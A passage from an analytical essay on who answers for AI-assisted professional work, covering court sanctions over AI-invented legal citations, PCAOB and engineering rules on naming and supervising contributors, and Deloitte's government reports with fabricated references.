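The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covers two English cases. In one, Frederick Ayinde challenged his local council for not housing him while it reviewed his application. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted his grounds for the challenge and cited five cases that didn't exist. When the council's solicitor asked about them, the law centre that had hired Forey sent a reply she had drafted, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain further. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

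Forey denied using AI, and nobody proved that she had. The High Court thought she had either deliberately made up the cases or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which can carry a prison sentence. The court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because they couldn't deal with possible failings by those who had trained and supervised her. It referred her to her regulator and asked the regulator to look at her supervisors too.

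Forey might have been better off if she had used AI and said so at once, because contempt requires that the person knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true. A lawyer who truthfully says "I trusted a chatbot" is negligent but not in contempt. That lawyer could still face an order for costs or a referral to the regulator, since lawyers have a duty to check AI research against authoritative sources.

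Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. He researched the law himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put the results into a witness statement without checking them. Of 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge hearing the application. Al-Haroun took the blame and tried to clear his solicitor. The High Court accepted that Hussain had believed the cases were real, so there was no contempt, but it referred him and his firm to the regulator. The court found it extraordinary that the lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

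Like Castel, the judges grouped people with software, comparing using unchecked AI research to relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. The English rule on helpers is also blunter than Model Rule 5.3, because a solicitor simply remains accountable for work that others do on the solicitor's behalf.

The court took the same approach to the law centre's staff. The paralegal who had sent the reply to the council was not at fault, because she had followed instructions. But the court referred her supervisor, Victor Amadigwe, to the regulator over his inadequate response to the council's warning and over whether he had made sure that Forey was competent for the job. Under Opinion 08-451, American lawyers should check the competence of anyone they outsource work to. The court added that in future cases it would also ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had made sure that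 their lawyers understood their duties when using AI.

### Lacey v. State Farm: AI work passed between firms

In the American insurance case *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as "special master" to handle part of the case, described what went wrong in a 2025 order in the federal court for the Central District of California. Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used several AI tools to generate an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there, who didn't know the outline came from AI and hadn't asked, worked it into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research before filing the brief.

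Nine of the 27 citations in the original brief were wrong, according to Above the Law's *Law firms use artificial intelligence to earn very real 31k sanction* (2025). When Wilner queried two of them, K&L Gates sent a corrected brief that left out those two but still contained other errors.

The two firms had to pay $31,100 between them, of which $26,100 was for the special master's fees and $5,000 went towards the other side's costs (Mealey's, *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors*, 2025). Wilner also struck out the brief and refused the further evidence-gathering it had asked for. ABA Journal reported that he didn't sanction any individual because he considered the episode a "collective debacle". But he didn't accept the use of AI as an excuse, writing that no reasonably competent lawyer should outsource research and writing to this technology, particularly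 without trying to verify the result.

K&L Gates's mistake is understandable, because lawyers who get an outline from an experienced lawyer at another firm will naturally assume that the sender has read the cases in it. Copeland could have corrected that assumption with one line, such as "AI draft, citations not checked". In this case, disclosure to colleagues would have been more useful than disclosure to the court or the client, although neither the Model Rules nor Opinion 512 covers it in much detail. K&L Gates could also have looked up the 27 citations in an afternoon, regardless of who had written the outline.

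The client suffered too, losing the chance to get evidence on the disputed issue despite having done nothing wrong. The plaintiff could recover that loss only by complaining to the lawyers or suing them. An AI error can harm a client even more. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case that a federal judge ended as a sanction for false AI citations. The judge then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had discovered them.

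### How many cases there are

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by generative AI. *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, published by The Decoder, reported that it listed 129 cases in 12 countries in spring 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had grown about seventeenfold to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company blog that reviewed the data.

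Part of that growth may be because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to check for fake citations. The database also includes people who represent themselves and so have no professional duties to breach. Charlotin says it mostly covers fake citations, along with other AI-generated arguments and a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't cover errors that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. Consultants have also delivered reports with invented references, but those cases seldom lead to published rulings, so there is no comparable count.

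Some recent cases involve more than invented precedents. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in an appeal against a murder conviction. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes the fine as one of a growing number of such sanctions. A quick search can show whether a precedent exists, but a lawyer has to read the trial record to check what a witness said.

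Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who filed fabricated quotations from real cases. When he learned this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 personally, while the firm was not sanctioned. If the firm's precautions were the reason, this is roughly how Rules 5.1 and 5.3 are supposed to work, because managers who make reasonable efforts have met their duty and the lawyer who ignores the policy is penalized.

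### Declaring AI use or certifying the citations

Courts can require lawyers to say whether they used AI, or to certify that their citations are correct. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that generative AI had not drafted any part of a filing, or that a human had checked any text it drafted. The federal appeals court for the region considered requiring a similar certificate but decided against it in 2024.

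A 2026 Florida rule change requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). On that wording, a lawyer has the same duty to verify citations whether they came from a chatbot, a trainee or memory. Late in 2025, a California appeal court fined an attorney $7,500 on similar grounds. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the judges reasoned that the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its content whether or not AI was involved.

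For legal arguments, certifying citations seems better than declaring AI use, because a lawyer who declares AI use may still have checked nothing, and lawyers can copy bad citations without using AI. Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the problem. Research that UNC Law Library cites found that legal research systems which look up real documents before answering still gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%. The article dates from 2025, and newer systems may do better.

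The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, drew sharper distinctions between kinds of document in its 2026 consultation on AI. It proposed that lawyers' arguments need no declaration about AI, as long as they name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. Witness statements prepared for trial would need a declaration that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence. Experts would have to identify any AI they had used for more than administrative tasks.

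As with ghostwriting, how much an AI's role in drafting matters depends on what the judge relies on. A judge reading a barrister's argument wants to know whether it is right and who will defend it, and barristers have long used other people's drafts. But a judge reading a witness statement relies on it being the witness's own account. If a chatbot changes "I think the light was red" to "the light was red", the statement becomes less truthful, even if the witness signs it.

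### How an AI system differs from a contract lawyer

The duties of supervision and confidentiality extend quite easily to work done with AI, because they belong to the lawyer. The rule that the lawyer answers to the client also extends easily, and it resembles the non-delegable duties of hospitals and schools. A firm must protect a client's secrets whether it sends them to a document-review company or types them into a chatbot.

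The advice on checking a provider fits less well, because much of it concerns protections that depend on the provider being a person. A contract lawyer can lose their licence, and may carry insurance from which the firm could recover some of the money it has to pay a client. They also have their own duty not to mislead the court, which gives the firm some reason to trust their work before reading it. An AI system has none of these. Its vendor may have money and insurance, but standard terms of service usually leave responsibility for the output with the user, and a small firm is in no position to negotiate them. Model Rule 5.3 refers to ensuring that a "person's conduct" is compatible with a lawyer's obligations, but software has no conduct of its own for a disciplinary body to judge.

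The closest match to an AI system in the ABA's outsourcing opinion is a foreign lawyer from a country where lawyers get little training and face no effective discipline. The ABA allowed such lawyers to do the work but advised much closer scrutiny. An AI system may have far more legal knowledge than that lawyer, and as models improve, checking all their output will look wasteful. Opinion 512 therefore lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. But the argument for checking less is weak for citations, because a search takes minutes, and in England anyone can search the National Archives' database of judgments for free.

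Like arXiv's ban, court sanctions work less well against errors that are harder to prove than an invented citation. A judge can rarely tell that a lawyer accepted a model's weak argument without thinking about it, and Castel noted that merely incorrect statements of law are not punishable under Rule 11. A client who loses because of a poor but genuine argument has to show that the lawyer was negligent, often without knowing that a model wrote it. The duty to tell clients when AI influences a significant decision can give them that information, which the citation rules don't.

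The contributor model has had almost no role here. Opinion 08-451 notes that someone who isn't admitted to practise may ordinarily work for a lawyer who is, provided the lawyer remains responsible and nobody presents the helper as an admitted lawyer. Listing Claude or ChatGPT beside the lawyers who sign a brief would come close to presenting it as an admitted lawyer, and would add nobody who could answer the judge's questions.

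## Auditors and engineers: naming other people's work and signing for it

A lawyer who signs a brief rarely names the paralegals and contract lawyers who worked on it, because the signer is responsible for all of it. Auditors of American listed companies must name some of their helpers, and can sometimes give another firm responsibility for part of the audit. The rules for engineers are less exact about naming contributors but stricter about who may sign.

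An audit is an independent check of a company's accounts, ending in a report that gives the audit firm's opinion on whether they are fair. Large companies have subsidiaries in many countries, so the firm that signs the report, called the lead auditor, often needs other firms to check parts of the business. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has rules on what the lead auditor must tell investors about those firms.

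### Form AP

Since 2017, the lead audit firm has had to file the PCAOB's *Form AP* for each audit report on a listed company. The form lists the partner who ran the audit and every other accounting firm that worked at least 5% of the total audit hours, with each firm's percentage. For firms below 5%, it gives only their number and combined share.

Suppose an audit takes 10,000 hours, of which a Polish firm works 800 and three other firms work 200 each. The lead auditor names the Polish firm, reports that it worked 8% of the hours, and reports that three unnamed firms worked 6% in total.

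By ticking the box for other participants on Form AP, the lead auditor states that it is responsible for their work and has supervised it, or has done enough checking of its own to take responsibility. A partner or officer then signs the form and certifies that, as far as they know, it contains no materially untrue statement. The form's purpose is disclosure, and naming a firm on it doesn't make that firm responsible to investors. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the PCAOB's acting chair described Form AP in December 2025 as part of the board's work on transparency.

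The partner also gets a ten-digit number. Partners who change firms receive a new number, but the new firm must list the old ones too, so investors can follow one person's audits from firm to firm. The identifiers that Resnik and colleagues propose for AI research agents would need a similar rule for updates.

Even rules this exact don't ensure accurate forms. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) reports that inaccurate or missing information on Form AP is the most common deficiency its staff find in audits of smaller public companies. Some firms had misreported whether another firm reached the 5% threshold. A firm that gets this wrong has to file a corrected form.

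### Dividing responsibility with another firm

The lead auditor can also decline responsibility for another firm's work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, it does this by saying in the audit report that the other firm audited part of the company. It must name the firm and give the size of that part, for example as a percentage of the company's assets and revenue. In the standard's sample wording, the lead auditor's opinion on a subsidiary "is based solely on the report of Firm ABC". CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reported when the PCAOB adopted the standard that this arrangement is uncommon and that the lead auditor does not supervise the other firm.

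The PCAOB's *AS 1205*, the earlier version of the rule, made clear that such a sentence only shows how the firms have divided responsibility and is not a warning about the accounts, though readers might take it as one.

The lead auditor can divide responsibility with another firm only if that firm states in writing that it is independent of the company and holds the necessary licences. The other firm must also have done its audit under PCAOB standards and issued its own report. It must be registered with the PCAOB if it played a substantial role in the lead auditor's report, or if the subsidiary is itself a listed company, broker or dealer. The lead auditor still has to make sure that auditors test how the company combined the subsidiary's accounts with its own.

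If the other firm doesn't qualify, the lead auditor can audit the subsidiary itself, limit its opinion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the audit.

Most other countries follow international standards, which don't normally allow this division. Under International Standard on Auditing 600, which covers groups of companies, the lead auditor takes sole responsibility for the opinion and doesn't mention another audit firm in the report unless law or regulation requires it. The lead auditor is in much the same position as a school or hospital with a non-delegable duty. Investors have one firm to hold to account for everything, but they can see more plainly from an American report with divided responsibility what the lead auditor did not check.

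### Specialists

Auditors also need help from people who aren't accountants, such as an actuary to estimate what a company will owe its pensioners or a geologist to estimate how much oil is left in a field. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers specialists the audit firm hires from outside. The auditor must look into the specialist's licence, experience and reputation, and find out whether the specialist or their employer has a relationship with the company under audit. The two then agree on what the specialist will do, and the auditor evaluates the result.

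The auditor doesn't have to redo the actuary's calculations. CFO Dive reports that the PCAOB takes a similar view of specialists who work for the audited company, and asks auditors to judge whether the work is good enough evidence for their conclusion. How closely an auditor must review an outside specialist's work depends on its importance to the audit, the risk of a serious error, and the specialist's skill. AS 1210 has no procedure for dividing responsibility, so the auditor answers for a conclusion that rests on the actuary's figure. Firms also leave outside specialists off Form AP and exclude their hours from the total.

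### Where an AI system would fit

An AI system can do work that falls into any of these categories, but it can't hold any of the roles.

| Role | Do investors learn its name? | Who answers for the work? | Why an AI system doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm with 5% or more of the hours | Yes, on Form AP | The lead auditor | It isn't an accounting firm |
| Accounting firm with less than 5% | No, only the number of such firms and their combined share | The lead auditor | It isn't an accounting firm |
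| Firm that shares responsibility | Yes, in the audit report | That firm, for its part | It can't register, hold a licence or answer in court |
| Outside specialist | Not on Form AP | The lead auditor | The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm |

Suppose a lead auditor wrote that Claude had audited a subsidiary and that the lead auditor's opinion on the subsidiary rested solely on Claude's report. If the subsidiary's figures proved false, investors couldn't sue Claude, and the lead auditor would say it had never taken responsibility for that part. The PCAOB couldn't ban Claude from auditing in any way that mattered to Claude. Firm ABC, by contrast, has a licence it can lose and partners a court can question, and the PCAOB can inspect its work if it has registered. The lead auditor can give up responsibility for the subsidiary only because Firm ABC has accepted it.

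The company that sells the AI system doesn't qualify as a specialist, even though it is a firm. An actuary reports on a particular pension fund, while the vendor of a general-purpose model gives no opinion on any audited company and probably doesn't know about the audit. The vendor's expertise is also in information technology, which the PCAOB counts as part of accounting and auditing, so the ordinary rules on supervising an audit team apply instead of AS 1210.

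The check on a specialist's relationships would still be worth copying for AI systems. An audit firm that used Google's Gemini in an audit of Google ought to consider whether the model favours its maker. The same problem could arise in audits of companies that AI developers invest in or supply.

AI could also change which firms appear on Form AP. If the Polish firm has an AI system do most of its testing, and its staff work 100 hours instead of 800, its share falls to about 1%. Its name then disappears from the form, although the firm still covers the same part of the company. The AI's work wouldn't appear either, because the PCAOB counts the hours of accounting firms and the people who help them, and its instructions don't mention software.

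The PCAOB could fix this by measuring each firm's share by assets or revenue, as it already allows when auditors divide responsibility. It could also add a line to Form AP for the names of AI systems and the tasks they did. The form would suit this well because lead auditors already use it to name others without giving up any responsibility.

### What regulators tell auditors about AI

The PCAOB has so far relied mostly on its general standards. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, says AI tools are widespread in auditing but still largely governed by rules that predate them. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* reports that some firms told PCAOB staff some years ago that their employees could use generative AI for administrative documents and first drafts of memos. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption*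 (2025) notes that the board's technology working group recommended guidance and field tests in May 2024, but the board didn't release the report until September 2025. New leaders took over in early 2026 and asked the public what the board should work on. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of the replies put AI at or near the top of the list.

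In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published what it describes as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), includes the reminder that "the human auditor is always accountable". In practice, those accountable are the audit firm and the "Responsible Individual", the person who signs the audit report for the firm.

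The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is mostly about how an audit can go wrong. The AI may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. An auditor may misread good output. Or the firm's procedures may let auditors rely on AI in ways that auditing standards don't allow, even if the output is correct and the auditor follows the procedures.

One of its examples concerns a company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every payment. An auditor prompts an AI tool to assess each control separately and then combine the results. Because the prompt doesn't mention weaknesses that several controls share, the tool may rate the whole system too highly. Every individual assessment could still be right, in which case a reviewer who spot-checked them would find nothing wrong.

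For AI agents, the FRC describes a "human in the loop" who sets the goal and then reviews or authorises the agent's actions at chosen control points. It warns that this person may not understand the task or may trust the agent too readily. An agent working on a long task may also repeatedly compress its original instructions to save space, until it is pursuing a slightly different goal.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the remedies into system design, certification of the tool, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms use professional judgement to decide how much of each to do, so a firm may check the tool thoroughly before release and rely less on reviewing each output. People normally treat a calculator this way, but the controls are closer to those for supervising a junior colleague. The FRC therefore mixes the tool and subcontractor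 models, as the English guidance for lawyers does.

### Responsible charge and plan stamping

American engineers put a physical or digital seal on plans and reports to show that the person in "responsible charge" of the work holds an engineering licence. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the body that links the state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work", as quoted in NSPE's *Responsible Charge*. The engineer must be involved from conception to completion and must make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them.

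Plan stamping means sealing plans that someone else prepared without the engineer's direction. If a builder gets drawings for a small bridge from an unlicensed draughtsman, then pays an engineer to review and seal them, NSPE doesn't count this as responsible charge, even if the engineer reads every page carefully. It doesn't accept a review of finished drawings as a substitute for taking part in the design.

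This can matter even if the bridge is sound, because a finished drawing shows what the designer chose but little of what the designer assumed or rejected. An engineer who wasn't there during the design may not learn that the draughtsman guessed the soil's strength. A cardiologist who checks a ghostwritten review has the same problem.

The rule lets engineers use outside help. North Carolina's rule used to refer to the work of an engineer's employees, but an amendment dropped the word "employee" and kept the requirement of direct control and personal supervision (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2024). Alabama requires engineers to be involved enough that the client can reasonably presume the engineer they hired is providing the service (Alabama Administrative Code, *330-X-2*).

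Engineers have a similar arrangement to auditors' divided responsibility. Under the code of ethics in NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, one engineer may coordinate a whole project and seal its documents, as long as the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed that segment. The coordinator of a hospital project can therefore seal the project documents without claiming to have designed the electrical system, because the electrical engineer has sealed that part. As in auditing, this works only if the other party is licensed and has accepted responsibility.

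### Licensing boards on AI

State boards have mostly applied these rules to AI without changing them. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) calls AI software a tool and holds engineers responsible for whatever they seal. They should review its output, protect their clients' data, and not use it to take on work outside their competence. The board decided its existing rules were adequate.

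NCEES adopted a similar position in 2025, adding that engineers should document the methods, data and assumptions behind AI-generated results. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the position to all its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board mentioned a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and analyses, but said the position isn't part of Idaho law.

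North Carolina is stricter. Its board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require the engineer to control all the data that goes into the AI system, supervise the work in progress as well as the final product, and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. The engineer must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

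The last requirement is easy to meet when an AI system has sized an ordinary beam, since the engineer can do the calculation by hand or with conventional software. It is much harder to meet when the system has searched a million layouts for the cheapest safe one. The engineer could verify that the chosen layout is safe but might not be able to find it without the system. Read strictly, the North Carolina rule would prohibit the uses in which AI adds the most. Requiring the engineer to be able to verify the result and explain every assumption behind it would protect the public nearly as well. The board may have preferred a test that is hard to fudge, because an engineer who stamps plans without reviewing them could also claim to have verified them.

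### The ethics ruling on AI drafts

In NSPE's Case 24-02, Engineer A used AI twice for the same client, once to draft a groundwater report and once for the plans and specifications of changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. NSPE asked its Board of Ethical Review whether each use was ethical and whether Engineer A should have told the client.

The board found the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the draft much as one would check an intern's, so the report counted as work under the engineer's direction and control. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's information without permission and hadn't cited the technical sources behind the text.

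On the upload, the board reasoned that entering information into an "open-source interface" amounted to making it public. But "open-source" means that anyone may inspect and reuse the software's code, and an engineer who runs such software on an office computer reveals nothing to anyone. The board's concern is reasonable for a website that keeps or publishes what its users type.

The designs were a clearer failure. Engineer A had never used the drafting tool, gave its output a cursory review, adjusted a few elements to suit the site, and delivered plans that lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board held that using the tool wasn't unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge and so should not have sealed the plans.

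The board drew on two older cases. In a 1990 case, it had allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. In a 1998 case, it had found it unethical for an engineer with no experience in construction design to offer design services after buying a CD-ROM advertised as making the work a matter of pointing and clicking. Engineer A had the expertise that the CD-ROM's buyer lacked but didn't apply it to the plans, which left the client little better off.

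The board quotes the definition under which reviewing documents after preparation isn't responsible charge, yet it accepts the report mainly because Engineer A reviewed it thoroughly after the AI had drafted it. Engineer A was involved before the draft existed, having observed the site for over a year, gathered the material and refined the prompts, but this doesn't resolve the tension, because Engineer A also supplied the information for the designs. The board distinguishes the report from the designs by the quality of the checking, and by that test a plan stamper who checked carefully enough would also be acceptable.

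I think the definition is the better guide for designs, and the board's more lenient approach is good enough for background text. A careful reader can catch a wrong description of a chemical in a report's introduction by looking it up, but a pump in the wrong place may look sensible on the drawing.

The board concluded that Engineer A needn't tell the client about the AI, based on a comparison with other design software. In its discussion, however, the board wrote that AI "fundamentally shaped" the report and the designs, and that this warranted disclosure. The board seems to have treated the AI as a subcontractor in the discussion and as a tool in the conclusion.

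In practice, its confidentiality ruling may lead engineers to disclose their use of AI. An engineer who has to ask the client's permission before uploading the client's data will have to explain what the upload is for. The client will then learn about the AI before the work begins, which is better than finding out after noticing that a report seems to have two authors. The engineer could avoid the conversation by running the model privately, and then only the contract or the engineer's own sense of fairness would require disclosure.

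### Keeping control of an AI agent

Engineer A's seal on the plans was misleading even before anyone found an error, because it indicated to the client that an engineer had directed the design. Under the rule against plan stamping, a signature is a statement about how the work was done as well as a promise to take responsibility for it, so accepting liability for mistakes doesn't make a false statement true.

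This standard is demanding for an engineer using an AI agent that can design a whole treatment system overnight. The engineer could keep control by setting limits in advance, such as flow rates, clearances and applicable codes, and by having the agent stop for approval before any choice that rules out others, such as where to drill the wells. These stops would work like the FRC's control points and would give the engineer the authority over work in progress that North Carolina requires. They would also slow the agent down, and an engineer who approved each one within seconds would still be stamping plans without properly reviewing them.

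Another option is to create a second party who can accept responsibility. NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If states agreed, a licensed engineer at the developer could vouch for the system's general reliability. But that engineer wouldn't know the soil under a particular site, so someone who did would still have to seal the plans.

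## Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Management consultants don't need a licence and don't put a seal on their reports, so a client who gets a bad report mostly has to rely on the contract. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the world's four biggest accounting and consulting firms, for about A$440,000. Deloitte was to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for people on income support, and check its code against the law and government policy.

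### From the commission to the refund

During the review, Deloitte proposed using generative AI to analyse the system's code and sent the employment department a paper on the tools and their risks. In a letter to the Department of Finance, which manages the government's list of approved consultants, Deloitte (2025) says the employment department agreed to one tool. It was based on ChatGPT and ran on the employment department's cloud account.

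On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the draft's footnotes. In the email, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, the official noted that three links led to "page not found" errors, several others contained stray spaces, and some page numbers were missing. Deloitte delivered the report on 4 July, and the department published it that month.

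Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told the media about the report's false references, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a journalist sent a list of them to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which has released it with other letters and emails. Two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford did not exist, though Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams didn't seem to exist either. A third scholar, Terry Carney, had published an article in the cited journal issue, but under a different title.

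Five days later the journalist asked about *Amato*, a court case over "robo-debt", the government's automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. Deloitte's report misspelled the judge's name and quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. According to the invented quotation, officials need evidence before they reduce someone's entitlements.

Deloitte told the Finance Department on 2 September that Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, just before issuing the report. They had asked the tools to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. They then reviewed the output but missed some errors. Deloitte also said it had told the employment department what caused the errors.

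The employment department disagreed. It wrote on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised at once for "poorly transcribed citations" but had never said that AI was responsible. The department asked Deloitte to correct its letter and repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded the money, about 22% of the contract price.

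The department published a corrected report on 3 October. Eleven days later Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This seems inconsistent with the statement in the September letter that staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and the firm's policies.

By December the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), which didn't name them. Officials said they might ask for more money if the Finance Department found that Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

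### The correction named a different tool

RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes the corrected report's methodology section, which mentions a "tool chain" licensed by the department and based on the language model GPT-4o. This refers to the code-analysis tool that the department had approved, though many readers would take it as an explanation of the invented references. When Deloitte listed its changes for the department, it mentioned recording "the agreed use" of that tool, but not disclosing the tools that had produced the false citations. Anyone who relied on the new disclosure would have checked the code analysis and trusted the footnotes.

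Deloitte's account of a formatting accident is partly convincing. If the staff's source list included Crawford's blog posts and Carney's article, a model told to complete the citations could have turned the posts into books and given the article a new title. But a formatting accident doesn't explain why the report cited Carney at all. According to the journalist, the report used the article to support advice about modular software design, while the article criticises excessive conditions on welfare.

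Deloitte said the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. Even if that is true, the false references misled readers, who would have assumed that the cited scholars supported the advice.

### Was the AI a subcontractor?

The Department of Finance's *Panel Head Agreement* (2023) sets the standard terms for consultants on the government's list. Unless an order specifies otherwise, a consultant needs the agency's written approval before subcontracting any work. The consultant must hold subcontractors to its own duties on care, confidentiality, insurance and audits, and stays fully responsible for the result.

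The agreement defines a subcontractor as "a party engaged by the Service Provider". ChatGPT isn't a party, so using it wasn't subcontracting on any ordinary reading.

The software's supplier could be a subcontractor, but the agreement exempts subcontracts made in the ordinary course of a consultant's business from needing approval. A firm-wide software licence probably qualifies. The exemption doesn't apply if the subcontractor can see the agency's confidential information, which normally includes drafts written for the contract. Deloitte said that MyAssist runs in a private cloud that outsiders can't access. Deloitte's letter doesn't make clear which version of ChatGPT staff used for the citations. If the operator of that version could read what staff typed, Deloitte may have needed approval.

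Deloitte was responsible for the errors in any case. It had promised due skill and care, and had to correct its own mistakes. The agreement also defines the service as advice that represents "the independent view of the Service Provider", so the department was paying for Deloitte's judgement, whether a person or a model wrote the footnotes. But the contract gave the department no reliable way to learn that Deloitte had used a model for them.

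The agreement also limited what the department could recover, because it caps a consultant's liability and generally excludes claims for lost goodwill. The department's secretary told senators that the report had made news around the world for unwelcome reasons. The government had little prospect of compensation for that embarrassment, and it also had to pay its own staff to check the footnotes.

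Consultants on the list must tell the Finance Department about serious matters that may damage the government's reputation. Deloitte argued in its letter that this affair didn't qualify. Finance officials had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

### The Newfoundland health report

In November 2025 a Canadian news site, The Independent, reported that another Deloitte report contained at least four citations to works that don't exist. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid C$1.6 million for the report, a staffing plan for the province's health service. Deloitte admitted the errors but stood by the plan. The province also stood by it, saying that the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model and that the false citations hadn't affected it. That month, Fortune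 found no public information about a refund.

A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided that it had no power to consider the complaint. According to *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026), the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a separate consulting company that isn't registered with the regulator. No accountants had worked on the plan.

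Bruce points out that the report is presented as the work of "Deloitte", a brand shared by a regulated accounting firm and the consulting company that wrote the report. Readers were therefore likely to trust it as the accounting firm's work, although no regulator could discipline the consulting company. A lawyer who files invented citations can face a fine and a disciplinary hearing, but in Newfoundland only the client could hold the consultants to account, and the client was defending the report. According to government emails, Deloitte approved a draft media statement, but the health department says it consulted the firm only about the timeline of the review.

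### New clauses on suppliers' use of AI

Australia had suitable contract terms before Deloitte delivered its report. The Digital Transformation Agency published model clauses on 17 March 2025, with help from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service. *Legal update no. 327* (AGS, 2025) describes them. A supplier that wants to use AI must first notify the agency buying the work and get its written approval. The supplier must also check the accuracy of the output and keep detailed records. The buying agency can ban particular systems. The supplier remains fully responsible for its work, according to DDG's summary of the clauses.

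But the Digital Transformation Agency offers the clauses only as guidance. Deloitte and the department had signed their contract three months before the clauses came out, though they could have added the clauses when they amended the contract in June 2025.

The Department of Finance has also put AI terms into the standard forms for hiring consultants from its list. An agency must now either refuse or consent to the use of AI. If it consents, the supplier may use only the systems the agency has approved, and must check the output and keep records. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns that refusing AI could make projects slower and more expensive. An agency also decides at this stage whether the supplier may nominate subcontractors. The forms therefore treat permission to use AI much like permission to subcontract,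 without calling the AI a subcontractor.

Brake reported in March that Newfoundland had changed its contract templates ten days after The Independent's story and added more safeguards in January 2026. Canada's federal purchasing department now requires suppliers to disclose any AI use in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

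| Rule | Must the supplier tell the client? | Does it need approval? | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian model clauses (optional) | Yes | Yes, in writing and in advance | Supplier keeps detailed records |
| Australian forms for consultants | Yes, in its quote | Yes, for each AI system | Supplier keeps detailed records |
| Newfoundland's tender forms | Yes, all intended or potential uses | The province may approve, change or refuse them | The province may audit the supplier's AI use |

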